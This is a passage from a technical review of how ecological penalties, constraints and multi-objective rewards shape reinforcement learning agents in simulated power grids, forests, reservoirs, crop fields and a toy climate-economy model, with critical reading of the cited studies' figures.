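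The more common remedy is *PID control*, which sets the multiplier from the current excess damage, the excess accumulated so far, and how fast the excess is changing. Using the rate of change lets the multiplier start falling before the damage reaches the ceiling, which reduces overshoot. Ramirez and colleagues needed a controller of this family for their cosine example because the plain Lagrangian method never converged.

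PID control adds three coefficients to tune. *LOCU* (2026) tested several settings on a task with more than one limit and found that only a narrow range of settings, including a coefficient of 0.001 on the accumulated excess, held damage fairly steady at the limits. It suggests that earlier evidence of robustness from tasks with a single limit may not carry over to tasks with several. This matters for ecological uses, since a farm might have separate limits on nitrate, water and soil loss. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates and corrects for outside disturbances. It reports less oscillation, but only in simulated environments.

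Ramirez and colleagues reply that the solution to these difficulties is better constrained methods, and that a fixed penalty only replaces them with the difficulty of choosing its weight. I think they are right about agents that learn in a simulator, where a training run that oscillates wastes computing time but does not harm any fish. But the designer should check the final policy, not just the average over training.

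### Paying for the task only when the limits hold

A designer can also enforce a limit without a multiplier, by giving the agent no task reward while it breaks the limit. The clearest comparison of this design with an ordinary penalty comes from electricity grids. In *Learning the Optimal Power Flow*, Wolgast and Nieße (2024) trained agents to choose low-cost generator settings while keeping voltages and line loads within bounds. Because these limits were electrical, the results are relevant to penalty design but aren't evidence about ecosystems.

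The *summation* design subtracts a penalty for broken limits from the task reward, as in r − λd. The *replacement* design gives

−cost + k if every limit holds, and −penalty otherwise

where the constant k should make any valid setting better than any invalid one. On the wheat field, a replacement reward with a ceiling of 15 kg would lead the agent to spread 50 kg of fertiliser, whatever the penalty's size.

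Wolgast and Nieße trained each design ten times on two problems. In one, economic dispatch, the agent controls 42 generators and minimises the cost of power. A summed penalty at ten times its default size left 0.126% of test cases invalid, against 0.097% for the replacement design with k set to an average cost. The two designs kept to the limits almost equally well, but the replacement came much closer to the lowest possible cost and varied less between runs. With a more cautious k, based on the worst cost in a sample, two of the ten runs failed badly, leaving 26% and 69% of cases invalid.

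On the other problem, voltage control with five generators, the tenfold summed penalty beat the replacement design with the average k on both cost and limits. Wolgast and Nieße attribute the difference to how the two goals relate. Among random actions in the voltage problem, cheap settings also tended to meet the limits, so learning about cost helped the agent to meet them. In economic dispatch, cheap settings tended to break the limits, and under a summed penalty the agent sacrificed whichever goal had less weight.

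In harvesting and fertiliser problems, as in economic dispatch, the most profitable action is often the most damaging, which is a reason to try the replacement design on them. But the evidence is limited, because each episode in these experiments was a single decision with an immediate result. The agents never had to learn about damage that arrives years later.

A follow-up paper, *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (Wolgast, 2025), treated the two designs as ends of a scale by varying how much of the task reward the agent still receives when it breaks a limit. An automated search tried 100 designs on each of five grid problems. Overall, a higher penalty weight improved compliance but raised costs. But on one problem, switching off customers' power when the grid is overloaded, a hand-made design complied poorly at all five penalty weights tried. The best designs from the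 search produced 7% more valid solutions than a conventional solver. Wolgast attributes their success to the training data, which contained more randomly generated grid states. An agent that manages a reservoir could plausibly fail in the same way if its training included no severe droughts, and raising λ wouldn't help.

### What a limit on averages allows

In a constrained Markov decision process, the limit applies to expected damage, which is an average over many possible futures. That may be good enough for damage that builds up slowly, such as nitrate pollution. It may not be for an ecological collapse, because a policy can keep average damage within the limit and still cause a collapse in some of those futures.

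Suppose a limit allows a 1% chance of collapse each year. A fishery's chance of surviving 100 years is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so its chance of collapsing is about 63%. To keep the risk over a century down to 5%, the yearly chance would have to be about 0.05%. The designer would need to simulate 59 centuries in a row without a collapse to be 95% confident that the risk per century is below 5%.

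Discounting weakens the limit further if it applies to damage as well as reward. At a discount rate of δ = 0.10, a collapse in 50 years counts for less than 1% of a collapse today, so an agent can stay within the limit by delaying the collapse. A designer can avoid this by leaving damage undiscounted.

The limit also offers no protection during training. The multiplier typically starts at zero, so the agent ignores the limit at first, as in the first two seasons on the wheat field. This is harmless in a simulator, but an agent learning on a real fishery could destroy it before the multiplier had risen far enough. An agent that meets the limit in a simulator may also fail to meet it at sea. Ramirez and colleagues make the same point about new data, and add that fixed penalties have the same problem.

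One response is a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability of a bad event instead of the average amount of damage. For the fishery, it might require that the stock have at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a floor of 50 tonnes in 100 years. The Lagrangian method can handle this if the designer sets d to 1 the first time the stock crosses the floor and to 0 at all other times, and doesn't discount it. Expected damage then equals the probability of crossing. But the agent gets very little to learn from, because a policy that just meets the limit crosses the floor in only one run out of twenty. Wolgast mentions a proposal to use chance constraints for power grids with uncertain supply, where ordinary limits are especially hard to meet.

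Another response is to apply the limit in every state and have a neural network learn a separate multiplier for each one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this makes oscillation worse, partly because the network may penalise safe states that resemble dangerous ones. It also proposes a way to stabilise training.

The most direct protection is to block forbidden actions. Before each harvest, a fixed rule could cut the catch so that at least 50 tonnes of fish stay in the water. This works from the first day of training, whatever the agent has learned, but it relies on the stock estimate. If a survey can overstate the stock by 20%, a reading of 60 tonnes may mean that only 50 remain, so the rule has to stop fishing at a reading of 60. The rule also can't prevent disease from killing the fish, so the floor needs a margin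 for bad years.

For a stock that can't recover, I'd combine a blocking rule with a penalty or limit that teaches the agent to stay well above the floor. The rule alone would let the agent fish down to the floor every year.

### Keeping two scores

*Multi-objective learning* treats task reward and protection as separate objectives and trains policies for several trade-offs between them. The useful policies form the *Pareto front*, the set of policies for which improving one score means lowering the other.

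Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on task and ecology. All three are on the Pareto front. Many people would choose the middle one, but it never has the highest weighted sum. If task reward has a weight of w and ecology a weight of 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w), and either the first or the last is always at least 5. A penalty is also a weighted sum, so no λ makes the middle policy optimal.

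A limit can select the middle policy. Requiring an ecology score of at least 4 rules out the first policy, and the middle one earns more task reward than the last. But this works only if the limit applies to every run. If it applies to the average, the agent can follow the first policy with a probability of 60% and the last with a probability of 40%. Its average scores are then 6 on the task and 4 on ecology, so it meets the limit and earns more task reward than the middle policy, but the ecology score is zero 60% of the time. The wheat field's cycle of five cleaner seasons and one dirty one is a mild version of the same strategy.

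Many multi-objective methods build their set of policies by training on one weighted sum after another. Here they would find the two extremes and miss the compromise. A designer who wants the compromise could reward the lower of the two scores, which is 4 for the middle policy and 0 for the others. Taking the lower score in each run and then averaging gives 0 to any random choice between the extremes, but averaging each score across runs first gives an even random choice 5 on both, which beats the compromise's 4.

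### BoreaRL: carbon against permafrost

The BoreaRL forest simulator shows how hard it can be to learn a set of trade-offs at all. The agent manages a northern forest and receives one reward for storing carbon and another for keeping the ground frozen. In each year of a 50-year episode, the agent chooses one of 25 actions, each pairing one of five changes in tree density with one of five target shares of conifers. The simulator then calculates the flow of heat, water and carbon in half-hour steps.

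In the main test, every episode had a different site and different weather. The agent saw a carbon weight w between 0 and 1 and earned

w × carbon reward + (1 − w) × permafrost reward

so one policy was supposed to serve every preference. Dsouza and colleagues compared three algorithms:

- *Variable λ EUPG* drew a new weight for each episode and gave the agent its running totals on both rewards. The method can apply a score to each run before averaging, but with a weighted sum the order makes no difference.
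- *PPO Gated* used proximal policy optimisation and blocked invalid actions, such as planting in a forest that was already at its maximum density.
- *Curriculum PPO* also skipped some training sites. A fixed random network gave each site a number, and the agent trained only on sites above a threshold, which moved according to how well it did on the chosen and the skipped sites.

Over 100 test episodes per weight, Curriculum PPO earned an average weighted reward of 8.5, PPO Gated 4.7 and Variable λ EUPG 1.7. A simple rule that aimed for 1,000 stems per hectare earned 4.3, so only Curriculum PPO clearly beat it. The average scores on each objective reveal more:

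| Algorithm | Carbon weight w | Carbon | Permafrost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum PPO | 0 | 2.5 | 7.8 |
| Curriculum PPO | 0.25 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| Curriculum PPO | 0.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| Curriculum PPO | 0.75 | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| Curriculum PPO | 1 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| PPO Gated | 0 | 8.8 | −0.2 |
| PPO Gated | 0.2 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| PPO Gated | 0.4 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| PPO Gated | 0.6 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| PPO Gated | 0.8 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
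| PPO Gated | 1 | 7.1 | −1.5 |

Changing the weight in PPO Gated hardly had the intended effect. When only permafrost counted, the method got its highest carbon score and a permafrost score below zero. It protected permafrost best at w = 0.6, so a manager who moved from there to weighting only permafrost would have lost permafrost. Variable λ EUPG protected permafrost when only permafrost counted, scoring 5.8, but its carbon score was negative both in that case and at the highest carbon weight tested.

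Curriculum PPO did better, but its results show very little conflict between the goals. Moving from pure carbon to a weight of 0.25 gained 0.8 on permafrost and lost 3.0 on carbon, while scores typically varied by 1 to 2 points between episodes. The pure permafrost policy isn't on the Pareto front, because the policy at 0.25 scores higher on both goals.

Dsouza and colleagues also report the *hypervolume* of each front, which is the area between the front and a poor reference point. Curriculum PPO reached 84.3, PPO Gated 23.6 and Variable λ EUPG 14.2. These figures are hard to reconcile with the averages, because Curriculum PPO's average scores of 10.0 and 7.3 would alone cover about 112 from the stated reference point of (−2, −2). The ranking is probably sound, but I wouldn't rely on the sizes.

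The permafrost reward was harder to learn than the carbon reward. Planting trees raises the carbon score fairly quickly and predictably, but the ground responds slowly, and trees can both warm and cool it. Conifers absorb summer heat but also catch snow, leaving less of it to insulate the ground from the winter cold. Broadleaved trees let deep snow build up, which keeps the ground warm in winter, but they reflect more sunlight when bare. Dsouza and colleagues conclude that, with PPO Gated, the steady carbon signal drowned out the noisy one from the soil.

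The reward formula's extra weight on warming may also have made learning harder. Dsouza and colleagues also trained PPO Gated with two more lenient formulas, and its average weighted reward rose only from 4.7 to 4.9 and 5.2, although scores under different formulas aren't strictly comparable. The strict formula was therefore only slightly harder to learn. It also protected the ground better, leaving about 0.1 megajoules of warming per square metre, compared with about 5 under the most lenient formula.

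Some sites also had much higher permafrost scores than others, whatever the agent did. Curriculum PPO mostly trained on sites north of 60 degrees, where the potential for warming was low, and skipped more southerly sites, where that potential was many times higher. Skipping them made learning more stable but did not protect the permafrost there, and a real forest manager can't choose to manage only the easy sites.

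Dsouza and colleagues trained one agent per algorithm in this setting, so another training run might rank the algorithms differently. They also estimate that a perfect agent would score about 50 on each objective, so even the best policies were far from the maximum. They present BoreaRL as a test bed for research rather than a tool for deciding what to plant.

### Power and river flow

Dams pose a more familiar trade-off. Releasing water through the turbines when electricity is most valuable can leave the river below too low or too high for the species that live in it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Multiobjective Hydropower Reservoir Operation Optimization with Transformer-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to operate the dams at Lake Powell and Lake Mead on the Colorado River. The agents had three objectives: more power, more revenue from water supply, and a smaller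 deviation from the flow that suits the river. For each dam, the deviation is

√ Σ ((Q − Qₑ) / Qₑ)²

where Q is the month's flow through the turbines, Qₑ is the ecologically suitable flow, and Σ adds up the months. Squaring makes large departures count for more. One month with no flow at all has the same effect on the score as a whole year in which every month is about 29% off.

Wu and colleagues used 171 combinations of weights, varying each weight in steps of 0.05, and rescaled the objectives so that none would dominate because of its units. An agent that broke the limits on water level, power or supply received no reward, as in a strict replacement design. The ecological flow was not among those limits, so the agents could reduce it to gain on other objectives.

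Policies that generated more power also tended to deviate more from the suitable flow. Compared with a widely used evolutionary algorithm, the learning method found a solution with 10% more power, 40% less deviation and 4% more water revenue. Those figures compare two search methods and don't measure how much task reward is lost by protecting the river. The smallest ecological weight was 0.05, so the results include no agent without an ecological term for comparison.

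The suitable flows also came from the previous ten years of river data, when both dams already controlled the river. As with the baselines for side-effect penalties, the agent learned to preserve a river that people had changed.

Sunil, Singh and Molakala (2024), in *Adaptive (re)operations facilitate environmental flow maintenance downstream of multi-purpose reservoirs*, compared two orders of priority for the Nagarjuna Sagar reservoir in southern India. They used an evolutionary algorithm, not a learning agent, and tested its plans on 10,000 artificial ten-year records of inflow. Under the existing order, the dam supplies farms and cities first, then generates power, and only then releases water for the river. The alternative releases the river's minimum flow first:

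| Across the best plans | River last | River first |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the minimum flow | 63–80% | 86–99% |
| Hydropower per year (GWh) | 3,408–3,650 | 3,452–3,703 |
| Unmet water demand per year (million m³) | 18–340 | 47–1,063 |

Putting the river first did not reduce hydropower, presumably because water released for the river can pass through the turbines. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the change needs no significant compromise on other objectives. That seems overstated, since the largest shortfall in supply to farms and cities tripled, to roughly an eighth of what they need in a year. Plans at the lower end of the range avoid most of that shortfall. Even when it had priority, the river didn't always get its minimum flow, because the reservoir sometimes held too little water.

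## How much task reward does the penalty cost in farm simulations?

In simulated fields, training agents with a penalty on nitrate leaching has reduced profit by between almost nothing and about 7%. The low figures are less encouraging than they look because some of the fields leached hardly any nitrate in the first place, and comparisons with a farmer's usual schedule include savings that came from better planning rather than from the penalty.

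### The reward for a season of corn

Most of these studies use Gym-DSSAT, which lets an agent make daily decisions in DSSAT, a crop simulator that agronomists have used for over 30 years. Each day the agent observes the weather, soil and crop and chooses how much nitrogen fertiliser to apply, which is usually none. Its reward is

w₁Y − w₂Nₜ − w₃Lₜ on the day of harvest

−w₂Nₜ − w₃Lₜ on every other day

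Y is the yield, Nₜ is the nitrogen applied on day t, and Lₜ is the nitrate leached that day, all in kilograms per hectare. The weights w₁ and w₂ are usually the prices of grain and nitrogen, so the first two terms make up the task reward. The penalty weight λ is w₃.

Because nitrogen costs money, the reward discourages wasting it even if w₃ is zero. To measure the penalty's effect, researchers have to train the same agent with and without it, which few of these studies did.

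### CropGym: a charge on fertiliser

In *CropGym*, the agent grows winter wheat in the Netherlands and decides each week whether to apply nitrogen, up to 120 kg. Its weekly reward is the grain growth beyond that of an identical unfertilised field, minus β times the fertiliser applied. Wheat and fertiliser cost about the same per kilogram, so β = 1 roughly accounts for what the farmer spends on fertiliser. The study used β = 10, so about nine tenths of the deduction is an ecological penalty.

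At that setting, another kilogram of fertiliser is worth applying only if it adds more than 10 kg of grain. The agent earned more reward than a standard schedule in three of four test years, and its yield was somewhat lower in two. The study didn't include an agent trained at β = 1, so how much of the lost grain was due to the penalty is unknown.

The charge per kilogram is also the same before a storm as in a dry week, so it encourages the agent to use less fertiliser but gives it no extra reason to avoid applying it before rain. *Nitrogen management with reinforcement learning and crop growth models* (Kallenberg, Overweg and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a later version with β = 10, the agent still fertilised in two dry test years when the best plan was to apply nothing.

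### Leaching in Florida

In *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2022) used a reward that gave biomass, nitrogen and leaching equal weights of 0.1, with a separate penalty for exceeding a total nitrogen allowance. On an unirrigated field in Florida, the agent and a standard schedule both applied 80 kg of nitrogen. Leaching was 33 kg under the agent and 65 kg under the standard schedule, and biomass was 6,311 kg and 4,673 kg respectively.

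The penalty can't explain much of that. Multiplied by the reward weights, the extra biomass earned the agent 164 points and the reduced leaching only about 3. The crop also took up 39 kg more nitrogen, leaving less in the soil to leach. An agent rewarded only for biomass would have had nearly the same incentive to fertilise at the right time.

Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, came closer to a proper test. Their agents controlled irrigation as well as fertiliser, and they trained them on five reward functions. The first was profit. The next three changed a price, and the fifth added leaching with a weight of 5, against 1 for nitrogen and 0.2 for grain. The table shows results for Florida, with profit always calculated at ordinary prices:

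| Policy | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Irrigation (mm) | Leached (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) | Profit ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local growing guide | 360 | 394 | 213 | 10,772 | 984 |
| Trained on profit | 200 | 120 | 36 | 10,852 | 1,425 |
| Trained with free water | 200 | 732 | 59 | 11,244 | 813 |
| Trained with double nitrogen price | 160 | 102 | 35 | 10,358 | 1,398 |
| Trained with leaching penalty | 200 | 138 | 39 | 10,926 | 1,417 |

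The agent trained on profit, with no ecological term in its reward, cut leaching by 83% compared with the guide. Adding the penalty lowered profit by 0.6% and left leaching slightly higher. The profit agent scored 1,673 points on the penalised reward, against 1,651 for the agent trained on it, so the agent trained with the penalty hadn't found the best policy for that reward. The penalised reward also made water about 28% cheaper relative to grain, which may be why the agent trained on it irrigated more. Tao and colleagues evaluated only one policy per reward function, so a difference of 3 kg could easily be due to chance.

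Most of the environmental protection here came from the prices of water and nitrogen. When water was free, the agent used the same amount of nitrogen but irrigated six times as much, and leaching rose by nearly two thirds. When nitrogen was free, the one case missing from the table, the agent applied 19,920 kg per hectare, of which 6,205 kg leached.

At the second site, near Zaragoza in Spain, the profit agent caused no leaching, compared with 4 kg under local practice, so a penalty could not have reduced it further.

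### Iowa in 1999: the weight from 0 to 50

*Learning-based agricultural management in partially observable environments subject to climate variability* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studies the penalty weight in the most detail. Its agent fertilised an unirrigated cornfield in Iowa in 1999 weather. The reward weights were that year's prices for corn ($0.07087 per kilogram) and nitrogen ($0.39 per kilogram), plus a penalty of $1.95 per kilogram of nitrate leached, five times the nitrogen price.

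They trained four agents on this reward. Two saw only the current day, and the other two had a *recurrent* neural network, which let them use the past five days of observations. Within each pair, one agent saw all 28 of the simulator's variables and the other saw 10 that are easier to measure. The last column of the table gives the task reward, worked out from their yields and prices:

| Policy | Yield (kg/ha) | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Leached (kg/ha) | Task reward ($/ha) |
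|---|---|---|---|---|
| With memory (10 or 28 variables) | 9,243 | 180 | 0.12 | 585 |
| No memory, 28 variables | 9,247 | 360 | 0.14 | 515 |
| No memory, 10 variables | 9,226 | 560 | 0.20 | 435 |
| Expert schedule, more nitrogen | 9,247 | 224 | 0.26 | 568 |
| Expert schedule, less nitrogen | 6,236 | 56 | 0.12 | 420 |

Compared with the higher-nitrogen expert schedule, the agents with memory used 20% less nitrogen and leached 54% less nitrate for nearly the same yield. Their task reward was $17 higher, almost entirely because they bought 44 kg less fertiliser. This makes protection appear to have had a negative cost, but the reduced leaching saved the agents only 27 cents in penalties.

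All four learned policies were trained with the same penalty, but one used three times as much nitrogen as another because of a difference in memory. A weak learner with the penalty earned less than the expert schedule, so beating an expert mostly shows that an agent has learned to farm well.

Wang and colleagues then retrained the agent with penalty weights from 0 to 50 times the nitrogen price. As the weight rose, total nitrogen stayed the same, but the agent moved its applications away from rainy days where it could, and leaching fell. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that the penalty itself changes behaviour, because the agent and the field stayed the same. Wang and colleagues describe the result in only a few sentences and don't give the yield or leaching at each weight.

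A short calculation puts a ceiling on the cost anyway. Let r₀ and d₀ be the task reward and damage of the best policy without a penalty, and let r₁ and d₁ be those of the best policy at weight λ. The second policy is at least as good as the first once the penalty applies, so

r₁ − λd₁ ≥ r₀ − λd₀

Rearranging gives

r₀ − r₁ ≤ λ(d₀ − d₁) ≤ λd₀

The loss of task reward can't exceed the penalty the agent would incur if it didn't change its behaviour. Suppose the agent without a penalty leached 0.26 kg, as much as the worse expert schedule. The loss is then at most 51 cents per hectare when the penalty weight is five times the nitrogen price, and about $5, or 0.9% of the task reward, when it is 50 times. The penalty could reduce task reward by 10% only if the weight were at least 577 times the nitrogen price.

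Protection was therefore bound to reduce task reward only slightly in this experiment. Even at the highest weight, the agent had about the price of 13 kg of fertiliser at stake, so it's not surprising that total nitrogen didn't change.

There may also have been little leaching left to prevent. The expert schedule that applied only 56 kg of nitrogen leached 0.12 kg, the same as the best agents. A single well-timed application apparently limited leaching as well as a trained agent did. Wu and colleagues, who also simulated Iowa corn in 1999, applied all the nitrogen when the plant had five leaves and got 0.11 kg of leaching, whether the dose was 160 or 280 kg.

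### Why changing the date is cheap

A crop needs nitrogen over several weeks, and the exact day it is fertilised within that period often has little effect on yield. An agent that can choose the day can therefore prevent much of the leaching by not fertilising before heavy rain, while still giving the crop the same amount of nitrogen.

Suppose a storm would wash away 6 kg of a 60 kg nitrogen application, but waiting three days would slightly reduce the harvest. At the 1999 prices, 6 kg of nitrogen is worth $2.34, or 33 kg of corn, so an agent without a penalty would wait if the delay reduced the harvest by less than 33 kg. A penalty of $1.95 per kilogram adds $11.70 to the value of waiting, so the agent would accept a loss of up to 198 kg, about 2% of the harvest. The penalty therefore changes the decision only when the delay reduces the harvest by between 33 and 198 kg. For smaller losses,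 waiting is already in the farmer's interest and also protects the well.

Using less fertiliser lowers yield more for the same reduction in leaching. The expert schedule with 56 kg of nitrogen matched the agents' leaching but produced a third less corn. In Florida, doubling the nitrogen price cut yield by 5% and leaching by only 1 kg.

The saving from better timing depends on how freely the agent can choose its dates. When Wu and colleagues limited an agent to fertilising every ten days, the restriction made almost no difference in Iowa but reduced biomass by 9% in Florida. Each application also requires a trip to the field. *To Measure or Not* (2025) deducts 10 kg of wheat per trip, which is about a thousandth of a good harvest and hardly discourages the agent from splitting the fertiliser into many small doses. A contractor's fee, or soil too wet to drive on, could matter much more.

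Timing also depends on knowing when it will rain. In *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning*, Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues (2025) simulated winter wheat at Lelystad in the Netherlands under the weather of 39 past years. One comparison policy was an optimiser given each season's weather in advance. With it, the simulated fields lost 37.6 kg of nitrogen per hectare, compared with 45.0 kg under standard practice, and earned the same profit. The optimiser also used about 8% less fertiliser, so timing may not account for the whole reduction.

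### Where protection reduced the harvest

Baja and colleagues also trained agents without that foresight, using reward functions from earlier studies. One had the same weights for grain, nitrogen and leaching as the penalised agent in Florida. Another maximised profit. A third, with a reward of their own design, had to keep two measures of nitrogen use within set ranges before it could earn anything for yield. The *surplus* in the table is the nitrogen supplied during the season minus the nitrogen removed in the grain, and nitrogen loss includes gases as well as leaching. The figures are medians:

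| Policy | Yield (t/ha) | Fertiliser (kg/ha) | Nitrogen loss (kg/ha) | Surplus (kg/ha) | Profit (€/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on profit | 9.93 | 290 | 46.3 | 120 | 1,490 |
| Leaching penalty | 9.05 | 140 | 34.8 | −11 | 1,390 |
| Nitrogen-use reward | 9.43 | 190 | 42.6 | 27 | 1,440 |
| Standard practice | 9.61 | 220 | 45.0 | 53 | 1,490 |
| Known weather | 9.73 | 202 | 37.6 | 40 | 1,490 |

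The agent with the leaching penalty lost 25% less nitrogen than the profit agent, but its yield was 9% lower and its profit 7% lower. It reduced nitrogen loss mainly by applying half as much fertiliser.

The comparison overstates the effect of the leaching term, because the two rewards also treat fertiliser differently. The penalised reward deducts the equivalent of 5 kg of grain for each kilogram of nitrogen fertiliser, whereas the profit reward deducts about 1.1 kg. That difference alone would make the penalised agent fertilise less. The 95% intervals for nitrogen loss also overlap slightly, at 31 to 43 kg for the penalised agent and 40 to 56 kg for the profit agent.

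The negative surplus reveals a second problem. In a typical season, the penalised agent's wheat removed 11 kg more nitrogen than the season supplied, which over time would deplete the soil. Agronomists call this *soil mining*. The penalty counted what washed away but not what the harvest took, so the agent reduced one kind of damage and increased another. Baja and colleagues had also given this agent limits on efficiency and surplus, but its median was outside both ranges. (As printed, the limits register a violation inside the range instead of outside it, which may only be a misprint.)

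A similar exchange occurs between water and climate. In a second study, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Agricultural Management Considering N2O Emission and Climate Variability with Uncertainties*, simulated a Michigan cornfield in 2012. They penalised leaching, nitrous oxide (a strong greenhouse gas that soil bacteria make from fertiliser), or both. The task reward here is again worked out from their figures, in the study's own units:

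| Penalty on | Yield (kg/ha) | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Leached (kg/ha) | Nitrous oxide (kg/ha) | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaching | 11,190 | 140 | 0.0009 | 0.314 | 1,338 |
| Nitrous oxide | 10,549 | 140 | 0.21 | 0.223 | 1,290 |
| Both | 11,305 | 180 | 0.175 | 0.251 | 1,301 |

The agent penalised only for nitrous oxide emitted 29% less of it than the agent penalised only for leaching. Its task reward was 3.6% lower, and it leached over 200 times as much nitrate, though still very little. The timing of fertiliser also affects nitrous oxide emissions, because wet soil emits more. But in this model emissions also rise by about 7.6% for every extra 10 kg of nitrogen, so better timing can provide only part of the reduction.

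Even the 3.6% is uncertain. When all three policies are scored with both penalties, the one trained with only the leaching penalty scores 1,307, while the one trained with both scores about 1,271. The agent trained with both penalties evidently missed a better policy, so part of the lost task reward came from poor learning. The figures also come from a single simulated season, and the study had no agent without an ecological penalty.

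### How far the numbers carry over to real fields

The Iowa result depends heavily on the weather of one year. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 1999 weather made warmer or drier, retraining the agent each time. With 2 °C of warming, the agent's original advantage disappeared, and the agent and the expert schedule both leached 0.09 kg. With 20% less rain, the advantage grew severalfold, with the agent leaching 0.008 kg and the expert schedule 0.115 kg. The researchers used the 1999 soil data in every simulation and gave no error bars for these comparisons.

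An agent trained on one year's weather can also do badly in another year. When Wang and colleagues took an agent trained on the weather of 1982 and tested it in the heatwave of 1983, the agent spread 320 kg of nitrogen. An agent retrained for 1983 used 110 kg and harvested 11% more corn. Both agents' rewards included the leaching penalty, so the penalty didn't prevent the first agent from overfertilising in weather it hadn't seen.

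The leaching figures are so small that simulator errors could easily be larger than the differences between policies. In some drought runs the figure is 0.001 kg, which Wang and colleagues describe as the simulator's smallest positive output and not a realistic measurement. For example, water running through cracks in dry soil could carry away nitrate that the simulator does not account for.

Timing creates a larger gap, because the simulated season ends at or soon after harvest. The Iowa agent applied 560 kg of nitrogen, and only 0.20 kg of it leached during the simulation. According to figures cited in the Michigan study by Wang and colleagues, even a much larger corn crop takes up at most about 297 kg, so at least 260 kg stayed in the soil or escaped as gas. Any nitrogen still in the soil in November could leach over the winter without affecting the agent's reward. If the damage measure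 covered the whole year, the total amount of nitrogen applied would matter much more, and applying it on dry summer days would do less to protect groundwater.

Agents on real farms would also have poorer information. Farmers can't readily measure daily leaching, which Tao and colleagues let their original agents observe. When they restricted the agents to what a farmer can measure, ordinary training produced a policy that never fertilised or watered. Training a second network to imitate the original agents fixed this, and in Florida the copy of the penalised policy gave identical results. But with realistic errors in the weather and soil readings, the copy of the profit policy earned 16% less on average, though still more than following the growing guide would. That loss is much larger than the 0.6% difference between the profit and penalty agents.

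Tao and colleagues planned to test their system on a real farm with crop scientists at the University of Illinois, but their published results, like all the others here, come from simulation. To isolate the reward lost to the penalty, a field trial would need to compare plots managed by agents trained with and without it, and keep measuring nitrate below the roots through the winter.

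## Do these terms keep a managed ecosystem going in the long run?

A fishery or a climate can look healthy for decades before it fails. In simulations that run for a century or more, agents with an ecological term in their reward have often kept the modelled world within its limits. Some forms of the term led to a world that no longer needed a manager, but others sometimes led to one that needed managing indefinitely. In simulated fisheries, agents rewarded only for their catch also looked after the fish they sold, so an ecological term probably made more difference for a predator that nobody fished.

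### A world economy in three numbers

Strnad and colleagues trained an agent to manage a toy model of the whole planet, called AYS after its three variables. A is the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level, in gigatonnes (GtC). Y is the world's yearly economic output. S is the world's stock of knowledge about producing renewable energy, which builds up with use and fades without it. Each year they change by

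A: emissions − A/50

Y: (0.03 − 0.0000857 × A) × Y

S: renewable energy produced − S/50

Output grows by 3% a year when there is no excess carbon, and more slowly as carbon builds up. Every dollar of output needs a fixed amount of energy. Renewables supply less than 2% of that energy at the start, and their share rises with the amount of knowledge.

The model has two boundaries. Excess carbon must stay below 345 GtC, and output must stay above $40 trillion a year, roughly the world's output in 2000. The world starts at $70 trillion and 240 GtC, according to *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a thesis that reran the experiment. (The original appendix prints 840 GtC, which would put the start far outside the boundary.)

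Without intervention, the model ends in one of two states. In the "green" state, excess carbon falls to zero while output and knowledge grow without limit. In the "black" state, renewable knowledge disappears, output stagnates at $48 trillion and carbon settles at 350 GtC, just past the boundary.

Each year the agent can choose one, both or neither of two policies. *Degrowth* halves the basic growth rate to 1.5%, and an *energy transition* uses taxes or subsidies to make renewables cheaper relative to fossil fuels.

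The agent learned by *deep Q-learning*. A neural network takes the current values of A, Y and S and estimates, for each of the four choices, how much discounted reward would follow if the agent made that choice and then acted as well as possible. After each simulated year, the algorithm adds that year's reward to γ times the highest estimate for the next year, and adjusts the network to move its earlier estimate closer to that sum. The agent acts at random at first and gradually relies more on its estimates. It also stores past years and trains on random samples of them. Strnad and colleagues used γ = 0.96 and up to 10,000 training runs.

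### Staying inside the boundaries, or moving away from them

Strnad and colleagues compared two rewards. The *survival reward* is 1 for every year the world is inside the boundaries and 0 otherwise. The *distance reward* is the world's distance from the boundaries divided by its distance at the start. A run ended if the world crossed a boundary. They therefore varied the form of the ecological term but included no agent without one.

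After enough training, agents with the distance reward always found a path to the green state. They began with degrowth and the energy transition together, because neither was enough alone. When output neared the $40 trillion floor, they dropped degrowth and kept the energy transition. If the world had built up enough renewable knowledge by then, it moved into a region that Strnad and colleagues call the *shelter*, where every choice leads to the green state and management can stop. An earlier analysis, which divided the model's possible states into a grid, had ruled out such paths.

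Some agents with the survival reward followed the same route. Others made the turn with too little knowledge and ended up in the *backwaters*, a region close to both boundaries with no renewable knowledge left. An agent there can keep the world inside the boundaries only by intervening repeatedly, and it can never get back to the shelter.

The survival reward gives an agent no reason to prefer the shelter. A reward of 1 every year forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 inside or outside the shelter. The distance reward is much higher in the shelter, because the world keeps moving away from the boundaries.

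Under the model's equations, the backwaters need constant management because neither ordinary growth nor degrowth can continue permanently within the limits. Without renewables, ordinary growth takes carbon to 350 GtC, which is too high. Permanent degrowth would halve both carbon and output, leaving output at $24 trillion, far below the floor. The agent therefore has to keep switching between the two, with degrowth in roughly 3% to 35% of years. A world that depends on this switching gets the same perfect survival score as one that doesn't, even though it would cross the carbon boundary if the agent ever stopped.

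The study doesn't show how often each reward leads to the backwaters or to the green state. Its plot of the two routes contains 100 runs with each reward, which Strnad and colleagues selected from runs that stayed inside the boundaries. All 100 survival runs in the plot end in the backwaters, but other survival runs reached the green state.

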